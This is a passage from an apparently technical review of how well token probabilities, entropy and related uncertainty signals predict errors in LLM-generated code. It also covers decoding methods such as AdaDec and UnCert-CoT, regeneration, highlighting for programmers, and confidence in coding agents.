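Token healing, a simple remedy, removes the last token or tokens from the prompt and requires the model's continuation to begin with the removed text. Its results were mixed. More exact methods consider every sequence of tokens that matches the prompt, and one of them restored accuracy on the copying task to 100%. A team that uses token probabilities in an editor should therefore check how its completion system handles the end of the prompt before interpreting low ones.

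### Spacing and the model's output

Token boundaries can also affect a model's answer when the prompt is complete. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) changed the spacing or naming style of programs without changing their behavior. For example, one tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but if a space follows the dot, which the language allows, `factorial` becomes a single token. In one translation task, adding only this space changed the model's answer from wrong to correct.

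The researchers tested nine models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters on fixing, summarising and translating Java and Python programs. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not cause differences. For each change, they counted how often an answer went from correct to incorrect or vice versa. This happened in 9.3% of the affected cases for changes to naming style and 8.3% for changes to spacing. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest model, was among the more stable ones, but up to 60% of its results changed under one rule.

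Most of this instability was not visible in average accuracy, because improvements and failures partly cancelled out. No single change moved the average accuracy of the nine models by more than 2.9 percentage points. The largest effect on one model came from adding spaces after operators in Java, which reduced the accuracy of Llama-3 8B from 43% to 35%. The largest models were usually less sensitive to spacing than smaller ones from the same family, but not consistently less sensitive to naming style.

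Tokenization may not be the only cause, because some of the new layouts are very unusual. On GitHub, `( )` is about 700 times rarer than `()` in Java, so unfamiliar style may have affected the models as well as different tokens. Li and colleagues found that results changed more often for programs where a name had split into different pieces. When the naming style was changed, DeepSeek-Coder-33B's results changed for 10.8% of these programs and 6.6% of the rest. But programs with many names are more likely to contain such a split and may also be harder, which could explain part of the difference.

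The experiment did not measure the models' confidence, but if a harmless change in spacing reverses about one result in twelve, a confidence score calculated from a single layout leaves out some of the uncertainty. Sampling more programs from the same prompt might not reveal this uncertainty, because every sample would start from the same tokens. Running the model again on a reformatted input might reveal it, but the model would have to generate a second answer.

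## Long-range dependencies: distant definitions and early commitments

If the words "at or above" are far from the averaging function's comparison, or in another file, the model may write `>` because `>` is common in similar code. Its confidence may not drop when this happens.

Code can also depend on code that comes later. The first lines of a function often settle how it stores its data, before the model has written the code that uses it. Every later token only has to fit that choice, so a badly planned program can show almost no uncertainty from its second line onwards.

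### Distant definitions

Suppose that habit alone would give `>` a probability of 0.95 and `>=` 0.05, and that a model taking full account of the comment would be certain of `>=`. If the comment has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, a simple mixture gives the right operator a probability of

$$p = w + (1 - w) \times 0.05.$$

The weights below are fictitious and fall as the comment moves further away:

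| Weight of the comment | Probability of `>=` (right) | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Entropy is highest in the middle, where the comment and the habit have about equal influence. It is low again at the bottom, where the model is almost sure to write the bug. Real models may not combine the two this neatly, but the example shows why entropy might not rise steadily with distance.

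Sometimes the prompt doesn't include the definition the model needs. Many completion tools search a project for code that resembles the unfinished function and add it to the prompt. In an example from *LongCodeZip* (2025), this works because `get_email_by_id` needs the similarly named `get_account_by_id`. The same search can miss a `Config` class whose values a `train_model` function needs, since the two have few words in common. Without that definition, the model can rely only on patterns it learned in training.

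Models can also follow a symbol's usual meaning when the prompt defines it differently. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version, the rules made `+` subtract and `-` add. Accuracy reached 90% under the ordinary rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex.

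Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested a case closer to everyday programming. They had Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters solve short Python problems, then prompted them again with a notice that a function or operator in their solution was deprecated. The models mostly used it anyway. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise put their swaps of built-in functions in the prompt, so a model can fail to follow a definition even when it is nearby.

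Bae and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether an answer would follow the prompt or the model's training. When they trained it on general-knowledge questions and tested it on code, its accuracy was near 50% in most layers but reached 81% in one layer of the largest model. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results overstates the probe's accuracy. Still, such a probe might give a warning where token probabilities don't.

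### Chained lookups

The best controlled experiment on distance in code is from 2024. Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, tested eight models on prompts of up to 8,000 tokens. The two researchers, who work at Apple, hid small functions among unrelated code and had the model complete a line at the end:

```python
def key():
    return value()

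def value():
    return "qmzrtb"

assert key() ==
```

The real prompts used random names as well as random strings, so the models couldn't rely on their training. The easiest task had one function that returned the string directly. Harder ones added one or two more calls, or joined the strings from two functions. Some prompts also contained up to five distractors, which were functions of the same form that returned other strings.

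In the example above, `key` calls a function that the prompt defines later. Assogba and Ren call this a forward reference. Swapping the two definitions changes nothing about what the program does, but it made a large difference to some models. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of three attempts was right, with two functions, five distractors and 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Called function defined first | Called function defined later |
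|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-7B | 87% | 34% |
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 82% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 23% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 94% |

The study's summary describes the loss as up to twofold, but it was larger for StarCoderBase-7B. Assogba and Ren suspect that the loss occurs because each token can draw only on earlier ones. A model that reads `value` first can connect `key` to the string right away, while in the other order it has to make the connection at the end. The pattern was less regular with three functions. With 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini did better with one forward reference (56%) than with none (39%).

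Two of the models, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B, used sliding-window attention, which saves computation by letting each layer look back only a fixed number of tokens, here 4,096. Both failed even the easiest task when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens away, although information can in principle travel further by passing from window to window through the layers. Reducing Mistral's window to 2,048 tokens made it fail at shorter distances.

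Assogba and Ren improved accuracy by adding a comment above each function, listing the functions it called and those that called it. Ordinary programming tools can work out these relationships. Averaged over all the models, accuracy rose from 47% to 77% on the three-function task and from 23% to 36% on the joining task. Some models improved up to threefold. Most of the benefit came from naming the callers.

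About a fifth of the wrong answers were strings from distractor functions. A model that has started to copy the wrong string might assign a high probability to the rest of it, as with other copied text, but the experiment measured only accuracy. It also used old models and random names unlike those in real code.

### Tests on whole repositories

Newer tests use real projects and much longer prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark on which nine models performed substantially worse on prompts beyond 32,000 tokens, although their advertised limits ranged from 128,000 to a million. They were weakest at understanding how parts of the code relate. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions about code of up to a million tokens, some models deteriorated markedly past a certain length,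 while others were more robust.

A long prompt is harder partly because it contains more irrelevant code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, removed this difficulty by giving seven models only the files that a test actually runs, up to 10,000 tokens. The models had to fill in the expected value in one of the project's own tests, which meant following the calls from file to file. They answered each of the 858 questions five times:

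| Model | First answer right | At least one of five right | Wrong first answers with a right one among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 80% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67% | 72% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 62% | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61% | 66% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 52% | 66% | 30% |

The last column, which follows from the other two, is the closest these results come to a measure of confidence. When the first answer was wrong, resampling would have produced a conflicting right answer about a third of the time for DeepSeek-R1, but only about one time in eight for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The wrong answers may also have differed from one another, which would be a warning too, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often.

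Changing the test inputs but not the code lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 67% to 59%, so some of the original answers were probably memorized.

In a second task, the models had to list the chain of files a test runs through. With only relevant files in the prompt, 95% of the files DeepSeek-R1 named were correct, but it named only 36% of the files in the chain. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models find direct dependencies and miss the ones further along. Some files may not have fitted into the prompt, which could explain some of the omissions.

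*LooGLE v2* (2025) tested chains of two, three and four calls, with 100 questions at each depth, and accuracy fell with each added call. Irrelevant text also lowered accuracy on the benchmark's finance questions. GPT-4.1 answered 93% correctly when given only the key information and 71% when given the full documents.

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. The larger limitation is that the tests measure accuracy but not whether confidence falls with it. If a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% and its confidence drops to match, a reviewer can still rely on the confidence.

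### What average perplexity hides

Developers often show that a model can handle long texts by reporting that its perplexity stays low. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found almost no correlation between perplexity and accuracy on long-text tasks. Their explanation is that few tokens need the distant text. To find those that do, they compute each token's probability twice, once with the full context and once with only the nearest part of it:

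$$\mathrm{LSD}(y_t) = \ln p(y_t \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p(y_t \mid \text{nearest part}).$$

They call this the long-short difference. If including the distant comment raises the probability of `>=` from 0.05 to 0.9, the difference is 2.9 nats. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2 nats, meaning that the distant text made them at least 7.4 times as likely. Fang and colleagues then calculated perplexity over such tokens alone, leaving out those that stayed improbable with the full context. This perplexity correlated at −0.96 with scores on one set of long-text tasks.

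*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that text more than 2,000 tokens away barely improved perplexity overall, but did help with tokens that the model could only copy from there. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* concludes that perplexity may measure only how well a model handles local information.

For code, *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 2-nat threshold to the last 8,000 tokens of long documents, comparing the full context with a nearer part. In ordinary repositories, 1.8% of tokens exceeded the threshold, compared with 0.9% in books. The share rose to about 7% when the researchers preceded each file with the source code of the library functions it uses, so the distant code still made little difference to predicting more than 90% of tokens.

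If a model's loss rose by 2 nats on each of those 1.8% of tokens and stayed the same elsewhere, its mean loss would rise by only 0.036 nats and its perplexity by less than 4%, even though a wrong prediction on any one of those tokens could break the program.

The problem is worse when a model scores its own code. If it confidently writes `>`, that token has low surprisal even before the scores are averaged.

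Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a Transformer of a common type confidently copies some infinite string at every length, then for every sufficiently long part of that string there is another string that the model copies wrongly, with nearly the same average log-perplexity. The proof relies on an earlier finding that changing one token in a very long prompt hardly changes the model's predictions, so the model still outputs the original string when one bit of the input is changed. The one wrong bit adds little to the average log-perplexity, since a penalty of 10 nats spread over 10,000 bits is 0.001 nats per bit.

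Gemma 3 4B behaved roughly as the theorem predicts. As the strings grew, its predictions for a row of 0s and for the same row ending in a 1 became more alike, and its chance of copying the final 1 collapsed. A similar case is a project setting that differs from the usual value by one token. But the theorem describes behavior as length grows without limit, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will miss such a setting.

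### Confidence and distance

The closest direct evidence on confidence comes from books. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters predict the text of six books from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens of context. With more context, the models' entropy fell and the probability of their top-ranked token rose, on the tokens they predicted wrongly as well as on those they got right.

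Hu and colleagues interpret this as growing overconfidence. That is plausible, but a model gets partly different tokens wrong with a short context than with a long one, which could account for part of the change. The experiment also varied the amount of context, not the distance to a particular fact. In prose, a prediction counted as wrong is also often a good alternative to the original word.

Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment for code, which would record token probabilities as a definition moves further away. The weak error estimates on real GitHub projects are only a hint that distance matters, because those projects are difficult in many other ways.

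The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would choose functions that each depend on one definition elsewhere, such as one that determines whether a limit is inclusive or what a helper function returns when it fails. They would write two versions of each definition, one that follows common practice and one that goes against it, and place it 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens from the function. They would keep the total prompt length constant to separate the effect of distance from that of length. They would also test each function with the definition left out.

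For each program, researchers would record the probabilities at the deciding token, the aggregated token scores, the functional entropy of several samples and whether the tests pass. If the model's predictions when the definition is far away match those it makes without the definition, the definition is not affecting them. Comparing AUROC at each distance would show which signals, if any, still separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

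Token count may not be the only sensible measure of distance. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) gives an example in which two uses of the variable `start_time` are 1,486 tokens apart but directly connected in the data flow. The experiment should therefore also record how many calls or assignments lie between the definition and its use, since the repository tests suggest that long chains are hard even in short prompts.

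### Early commitments

A different function illustrates the second problem. It should count how many different people appear in a visitor log:

```python
def count_visitors(log):
    seen = []
    for name, day in log:
        seen.append(name)
    return len(seen)
```

If Ana came twice and Ben once, this function should return 2, but it returns 3. If the model had started with a dictionary, `seen = {}`, it would probably have continued with `seen[name] = day`. A dictionary keeps each name only once, so the result would have been right.

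Suppose the model gives the list a probability of 0.55 and the dictionary 0.45, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each of the other 39 tokens has a probability of 0.99, with one harmless alternative. A programmer would expect a call to `append` after `[]`, so its high probability is reasonable. But this is the probability of `append` given a list, and it doesn't measure whether a list was a good choice.

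The choice would not matter if nobody could appear in the log twice. The table compares the two situations:

| Score | Visitors can return, so the list is wrong | Nobody returns, so either works |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy, in nats | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Maximum token entropy, in nats | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Functional entropy, in nats | 0.69 | 0 |

Mean entropy is low in both cases because the other tokens dilute the entropy at the choice between a list and a dictionary. Maximum entropy locates the right line but cannot show whether the choice matters. Comparing sampled programs can, because the list and dictionary versions give different results only when someone returns. The comparison doesn't identify the better version, and a majority vote would slightly favour the list.

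All three scores would be low if the model had strongly preferred the list. The samples also have to start before the choice is made, because if a user has already typed `seen = []`, every completion continues from that line.

Early commitments also make it harder to say where the mistake is. The smallest repair here is probably to change `len(seen)` to `len(set(seen))`, which removes the duplicates at the end. Labels based on the smallest repair, like those of Gros and Devanbu, would mark the last line as wrong and the uncertain `[]` as correct, even though the model gave every token in the last line a probability of 99%.

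Real outputs do show isolated peaks of uncertainty. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) plots the entropy of an answer by Qwen3.5-9B. It is near zero at most steps, but peaks early on, when the model settles on Britain as the subject, and again later, when it chooses a name. *EARL* found similar peaks in hardware code. But an answer can also go wrong away from the peak. In about 80% of the failures that *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examines, the first token still fitted the correct answer and the model went wrong afterwards.

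Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, tried to find out when a model settles on its answer. They cut off its output at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations from each. They counted the answer as settled at the first point where at least six of the eight continuations were correct, or seven for models with reasoning switched off. On HumanEval, 85% to 88% of the tokens came after that point.

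Since the first cut was at 10%, the highest possible figure was 90%. Most of these problems must therefore have counted as settled at the first check, and some may have been so easy that the model would have solved them from any starting point. The method also tests only for correct answers, so it cannot show how early a model commits to a wrong one.

Wang and Zhu's entropy measurements only partly fit the visitor example. With reasoning switched off, the Qwen3 models' entropy after the settling point was 0.70 to 0.87 times its earlier level, as expected if later tokens follow from a decision. With reasoning on, it rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level. These models could also abandon a good answer. On mathematics problems, agreement among Qwen3-32B's continuations fell from 81% halfway through its reasoning to 68% near the end. A model that writes code directly cannot reconsider in this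 way, which is one reason to look ahead before settling an uncertain token.

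## Whether acting on uncertainty improves code

A confidence score can help a team decide which programs to review, but it can also control how the model writes. A decoder might take more time where the model is unsure, or discard a low-confidence program and start again. This is a harder test for an uncertainty signal, because the intervention has to produce better code than the model would have written otherwise.

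### Higher temperature at the start of a block

An early method used a token's position instead of its measured uncertainty. *Hot or Cold?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used CodeGen-2B to score correct solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. On average, the first token of a line was harder to predict than about 70% of the tokens in the same program, and the first token of an indented block was harder than about 80%.

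Adaptive temperature sampling (AdapT) uses a high temperature for the first token of each code block and a low one everywhere else. With 15 samples per problem, CodeGeeX-13B solved 40.9% of HumanEval problems at least once using AdapT, compared with 36.0% at the best of four fixed temperatures. But a single AdapT sample was correct 18.8% of the time, about the same as greedy decoding (18.9%). AdapT makes the programs more varied, which helps if a test suite or some other check can pick out a correct one.

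### Reasoning before an uncertain line

UnCert-CoT, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, measures uncertainty at the first token after each line's indentation. The measure is either the entropy divided by its maximum possible value or one minus the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the result is below a threshold, the model writes the line by greedy decoding. If it is above, the model samples five short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a candidate line. The method then keeps the candidate whose tokens have the largest average gap between the top two probabilities.

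The table shows the share of problems solved with the entropy version. MHPP is a set of 210 harder Python problems.

| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, UnCert-CoT | MHPP, greedy | MHPP, UnCert-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 48.1% | 55.5% | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 42.6% | 46.3% | 16.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59.1% | 59.8% | 32.9% | 33.8% |

The study's main claim is a 6.1% relative improvement on MHPP for DeepSeek-Coder, which amounts to three more problems solved. Another table gives the same model's greedy score as 23.3%, which is also a difference of three problems, so the gain may be noise. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the strongest of the three models, the gain on HumanEval was one problem.

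DeepSeek-Coder's larger gain on HumanEval may come mostly from reasoning itself rather than from choosing when to reason. When the model always wrote a plan before the code, regardless of its uncertainty, it solved 54.2% of the problems, only two fewer problems than with UnCert-CoT. On MHPP, however, planning every time lowered its score to 19.0%. UnCert-CoT also did worse than greedy decoding when the threshold was below 0.1, which made the model reason more often. For these models, reasoning only at selected points does seem to help somewhat.

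The best entropy thresholds were between 0.2 and 0.3. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 0.2 corresponds to about 2.1 nats, so the method triggers only when many continuations are plausible. It would not trigger on an even split between `>` and `>=`, whose entropy is only 0.69 nats. Zhu and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same two benchmarks, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

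### Looking ahead at uncertain tokens

AdaDec, the decoder that He and colleagues built, checks every token. It relies on the correlation they found between entropy and the rank of the correct token. If the correct token often ranks second or third when entropy is high, examining the top few candidates more closely might find it.

The researchers first learn an entropy threshold for each model. They feed the model correct solutions to BigCodeBench problems and record, at each step, the entropy $H$ and whether the model's top-ranked token matches the solution's. They then fit a curve for the probability of a match:

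$$P(\text{match} \mid H) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 H).$$

From this curve they choose the cut-off probability $p^*$ that classifies held-out steps most accurately, and convert it into an entropy threshold:

$$\tau = \frac{\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \beta_0}{\beta_1}.$$

The thresholds range from 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B to 1.32 for Qwen3-0.6B. While the model writes, AdaDec repeats the following steps for each token:

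1. Compute the entropy. If it is no higher than $\tau$, take the top-ranked token and move on.
2. Otherwise, pause and consider the three top-ranked tokens.
3. Extend each of the three by up to five more tokens, using greedy decoding.
4. Score each continuation by the average log-probability of its tokens, including the first.
5. Keep the first token of the best continuation and discard the rest.

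Three candidates is a reasonable number because the solution's token ranked 2.6 to 3.4 on average when entropy was above the threshold and 1.1 to 1.3 when it was below.

In one HumanEval problem, a function must check whether all the keys of a dictionary are in the same case. Greedy decoding produced a program that treated every key as a string, so it crashed when a key was a number. The entropy at the start of the decisive line was 2.20. AdaDec paused decoding there and selected `if`, which led to a check that the keys were strings.

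The method can miss choices between only a few options. The comparison in the averaging function has an entropy of 0.33 nats, below all nine learned thresholds. If the study uses natural logarithms, even a 50/50 split between two options would exceed only one of them. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the published accuracy figures imply that the threshold catches only about 36% of the steps where the top-ranked token differs from the solution's, though many of these differences are harmless.

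Lookahead can also stop too early. In the visitor-counting function, the five tokens after `seen = []` or `seen = {}` would be the start of the same `for` loop, so the lookahead would end before the line where the list and the dictionary are used differently. Because the score measures how predictable a continuation is, a common mistake can also score better than an unusual but correct solution.

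### AdaDec's results

He et al. tested nine open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding in the share of problems solved, in percentage points. Beam search keeps the three most probable partial programs throughout. DevEval contains tasks from real repositories.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DevEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapT | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
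| Beam search | +3.1 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| AdaDec | +3.6 | +7.6 | +4.5 |

AdaDec beat greedy decoding in all 27 combinations of model and benchmark, which is unlikely to be chance. It beat beam search in 19, tied in one and lost in seven. AdaDec paused at about 7% of tokens on average and added 7 seconds per DevEval problem, while beam search added 25.

A few models account for much of AdaDec's average gain on MBPP+. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 9.5% to 30.4% and Qwen3-8B from 29.4% to 47.1%, while the DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 code models gained only 1 to 2.4 points. Qwen3-8B's greedy score is suspiciously low, since the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 40.5%. The researchers note that greedy decoding sometimes produced repetitive loops or rambling output, which AdaDec could avoid. Some of the largest gains may therefore come from preventing these failures rather than from correcting bugs in otherwise sensible programs.

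### Regenerating whole programs

Replacing a whole program is riskier than reconsidering one token, because the original may have been correct. Suppose a signal flags a share $f$ of programs. If a share $q$ of the flagged programs were correct and a share $s$ of their replacements are correct, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = f(s - q).$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, 60 are correct. An uncertainty signal flags 40 programs, of which 20 are correct. The signal is informative, because 50% of the flagged programs are correct, compared with 67% of the others. But if all the flagged programs are replaced and 45% of the replacements are correct, accuracy falls from 60% to 58%. Withholding a program when samples disagree avoids this problem, since nothing replaces it.

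Rakasi and colleagues tested regeneration with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They estimated uncertainty with a probe that predicts functional entropy. In the first method, the model rewrites a program until the estimated uncertainty falls below a threshold, with at most five attempts. In the second, which they call adaptive decoding, the probe estimates uncertainty before the model writes the program. If the estimate is high, the model uses a decoder with learned entropy thresholds, modelled on AdaDec. In the third, the model rewrites the program until it passes its tests, again with at most five attempts.

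| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Regenerate if uncertain | Adaptive decoding | Regenerate until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval:** Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 29% | 42% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 81% | 77% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 61% | 58% | 55% | 87% |
| **BigCodeBench:** Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30% | 26% | 25% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 18% | 24% | 19% | 38% |

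Regenerating code when uncertainty was high lowered accuracy in five of six settings, and adaptive decoding lowered it in four. Only regeneration with tests raised accuracy in every setting. (One passage in the study gives the count for adaptive decoding as five of six HumanEval settings, but there were only three HumanEval settings, and it lowered accuracy in two of them.)

The losses are small in absolute terms. The HumanEval results come from 31 problems and the BigCodeBench results from 155. One HumanEval problem is therefore worth 3.2 percentage points, and two of the three losses from regeneration on that benchmark were one problem each. Over both benchmarks, regeneration on uncertainty lost a total of 16 problems across five settings and gained nine in the sixth. This is reasonable evidence that the method doesn't help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

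Regeneration with tests succeeds partly because its rule keeps any program that passes, so $q$ is zero and accuracy on those tests can't fall. A developer usually has fewer tests than a benchmark does, and a program that passes them may still be wrong.

Rakasi and colleagues' strongest signal has a similar problem. They call it P(True), which usually means a model's own judgement of its code, but they compute it as the share of several sampled programs that pass the tests. It correlated with correctness at 0.84 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen, but a problem's pass rate will almost inevitably correlate with whether another attempt passes. Computing it also requires running tests, so it can't replace them.

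The probe that triggered regeneration was much weaker, with correlations of −0.20 to −0.48. For Llama, it was the weakest of the five signals in the study. The experiment therefore shows that a weak, easily computed signal is a poor reason to discard a program, but a stronger one might still work. Rathnasuriya and Yang give another reason to expect false alarms, since even the entropy of the most uncertain 10% of tokens overlapped heavily between OpenCoder's passing and failing programs on MBPP+.

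### Why adaptive decoding helped in one study and not the other

Rakasi et al. tuned their entropy thresholds on BigCode data and then used them on HumanEval. They suspect this mismatch is why the thresholds did not transfer well, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. He et al. also learned their thresholds on BigCodeBench and saw gains on three other benchmarks. In Rakasi et al.'s experiment, adaptive decoding lowered accuracy for two of three models even on BigCodeBench, where the thresholds should have fitted best.

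AdaDec also tolerates moderate errors in the threshold. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, relearning the threshold on two sets of data-science problems changed it by only 0.01 and 0.07. Shifting it by 0.1 in either direction hardly changed the model's HumanEval+ score, and even with a shift of 0.5 the model scored higher than with greedy decoding.

Using one threshold for every model is a bigger problem. With a fixed threshold of 1.2, the average gain on HumanEval+ was about half as large. Qwen3-4B, whose learned threshold was 0.71, did slightly worse than with greedy decoding.

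Chance and differences in implementation are more plausible explanations. In the two studies, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved five more of 164 problems with AdaDec and two fewer of 31 with Rakasi and colleagues' version, and differences this small can easily occur by chance. Their version also made a single decision for the whole program. It took 1.9 to 10 times as long as greedy decoding, compared with about 1.6 times for AdaDec with this model on HumanEval+. A direct comparison would run both versions on the same few hundred problems.

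### Highlighting tokens for programmers

Uncertainty signals can also show a programmer where to look, without changing the code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three Python tasks with faulty solutions by Codex. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit.

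The researchers predicted the edits from the work of nine earlier participants. Six of them had repaired each solution, and the edit highlights marked any token that at least four had changed. The low-probability highlights marked tokens with a probability below 0.694, a threshold that highlighted about as much text.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
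| Average share of unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Tasks that reached the 10-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. The advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant. Many programmers reached the time limit, which makes the comparison less precise.

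Low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as `def`, `return`, comparison operators and new variable names. In one task, they did not mark a function name that didn't match the request or keywords that don't exist in Python. Programmers seem to have learned to ignore these highlights. They left 74% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 77% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. When the highlights instead marked tokens likely to be edited, the share left unchanged fell from 54% without highlighting to 35% with it.

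The edit highlights were close to an ideal case, because they came from people who had already repaired the same programs. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet, as a trained probe is meant to do.

Accurate highlights can still encourage people to stop looking for other errors. In a base-7 conversion task, deleting the one highlighted character made the program pass the tests the programmers could see, but it still failed on an edge case. Three of nine people with edit highlights submitted this faulty version, about as many as with low-probability highlights (three of ten) or no highlights (two of eleven). Those with edit highlights submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 9.1 and 7.5 in the other two groups, but the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

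Programmers also disliked a design that showed one confidence score for the whole program. They said it would not help them find the error, and one pointed out that any program scoring below 100% would still need debugging.

### Confidence in coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs commands and reacts to the results, often over dozens of steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three leading models of the time could predict their own success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

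| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted afterwards | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The predictions were far too high and barely separated successes from failures. AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 for predictions made before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 for those made after it. The drop may mean that the reviewing model overestimates the chance of success when a solution looks plausible, but the differences were not statistically significant.

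Claude's confidence often fell as the work went on, with its average estimate dropping from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. This drop was not a useful warning of failure, because it was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs first gave lower and better calibrated estimates. In one case, the model gave a solution an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review, but only 25% when it looked for bugs first and found that another function would still leave out the new field. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so the search only corrected the general optimism. Platt scaling did this better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For the other two models, estimates fell more on failures, but the difference could be due to chance.

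Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Signals from inside the model work better, at least for small models. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on Bash, SQL and Python tasks of up to ten turns. Rescaled average token probability had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.70. A classifier that used how the probabilities changed over the run reached 0.58 to 0.80. The better of two methods based on internal activations reached 0.70 to 0.84 and did best in all nine settings. The researchers trained and tested on the same kinds of task, so these methods may do worse on unfamiliar work, as probes for single programs did.

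Good predictions at the end of a run can come too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) warns that an agent's early mistake can stay hidden for several steps, until recovery is difficult or impossible. The paper describes a monitor that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. This could catch an early mistake, but the monitor has to judge the action without seeing its result.

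In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) measured what happens when a system acts on such warnings. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a coding agent and used it to estimate how surprising each of the agent's tokens was, so the method works with models whose providers hide token probabilities. A simple classifier then predicted whether the agent's next action would run without an error.

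For Qwen3-Coder-480B on SWE-bench Verified, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the agent's average log-probability over the latest step and 0.57 for its stated confidence. Separating the agent's reasoning from its actions accounted for about 0.05 of the classifier's AUROC. Reasoning had much higher entropy than the actions that followed, so averaging the two hid small signs of trouble in the actions.

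When the classifier predicted an error, the system blocked the action and asked the agent to plan again:

| | SWE-bench Verified, no blocking | With blocking | DA-Code, no blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that caused an error | 21% | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| Tasks solved | 49% | 44% | 64% | 63% |

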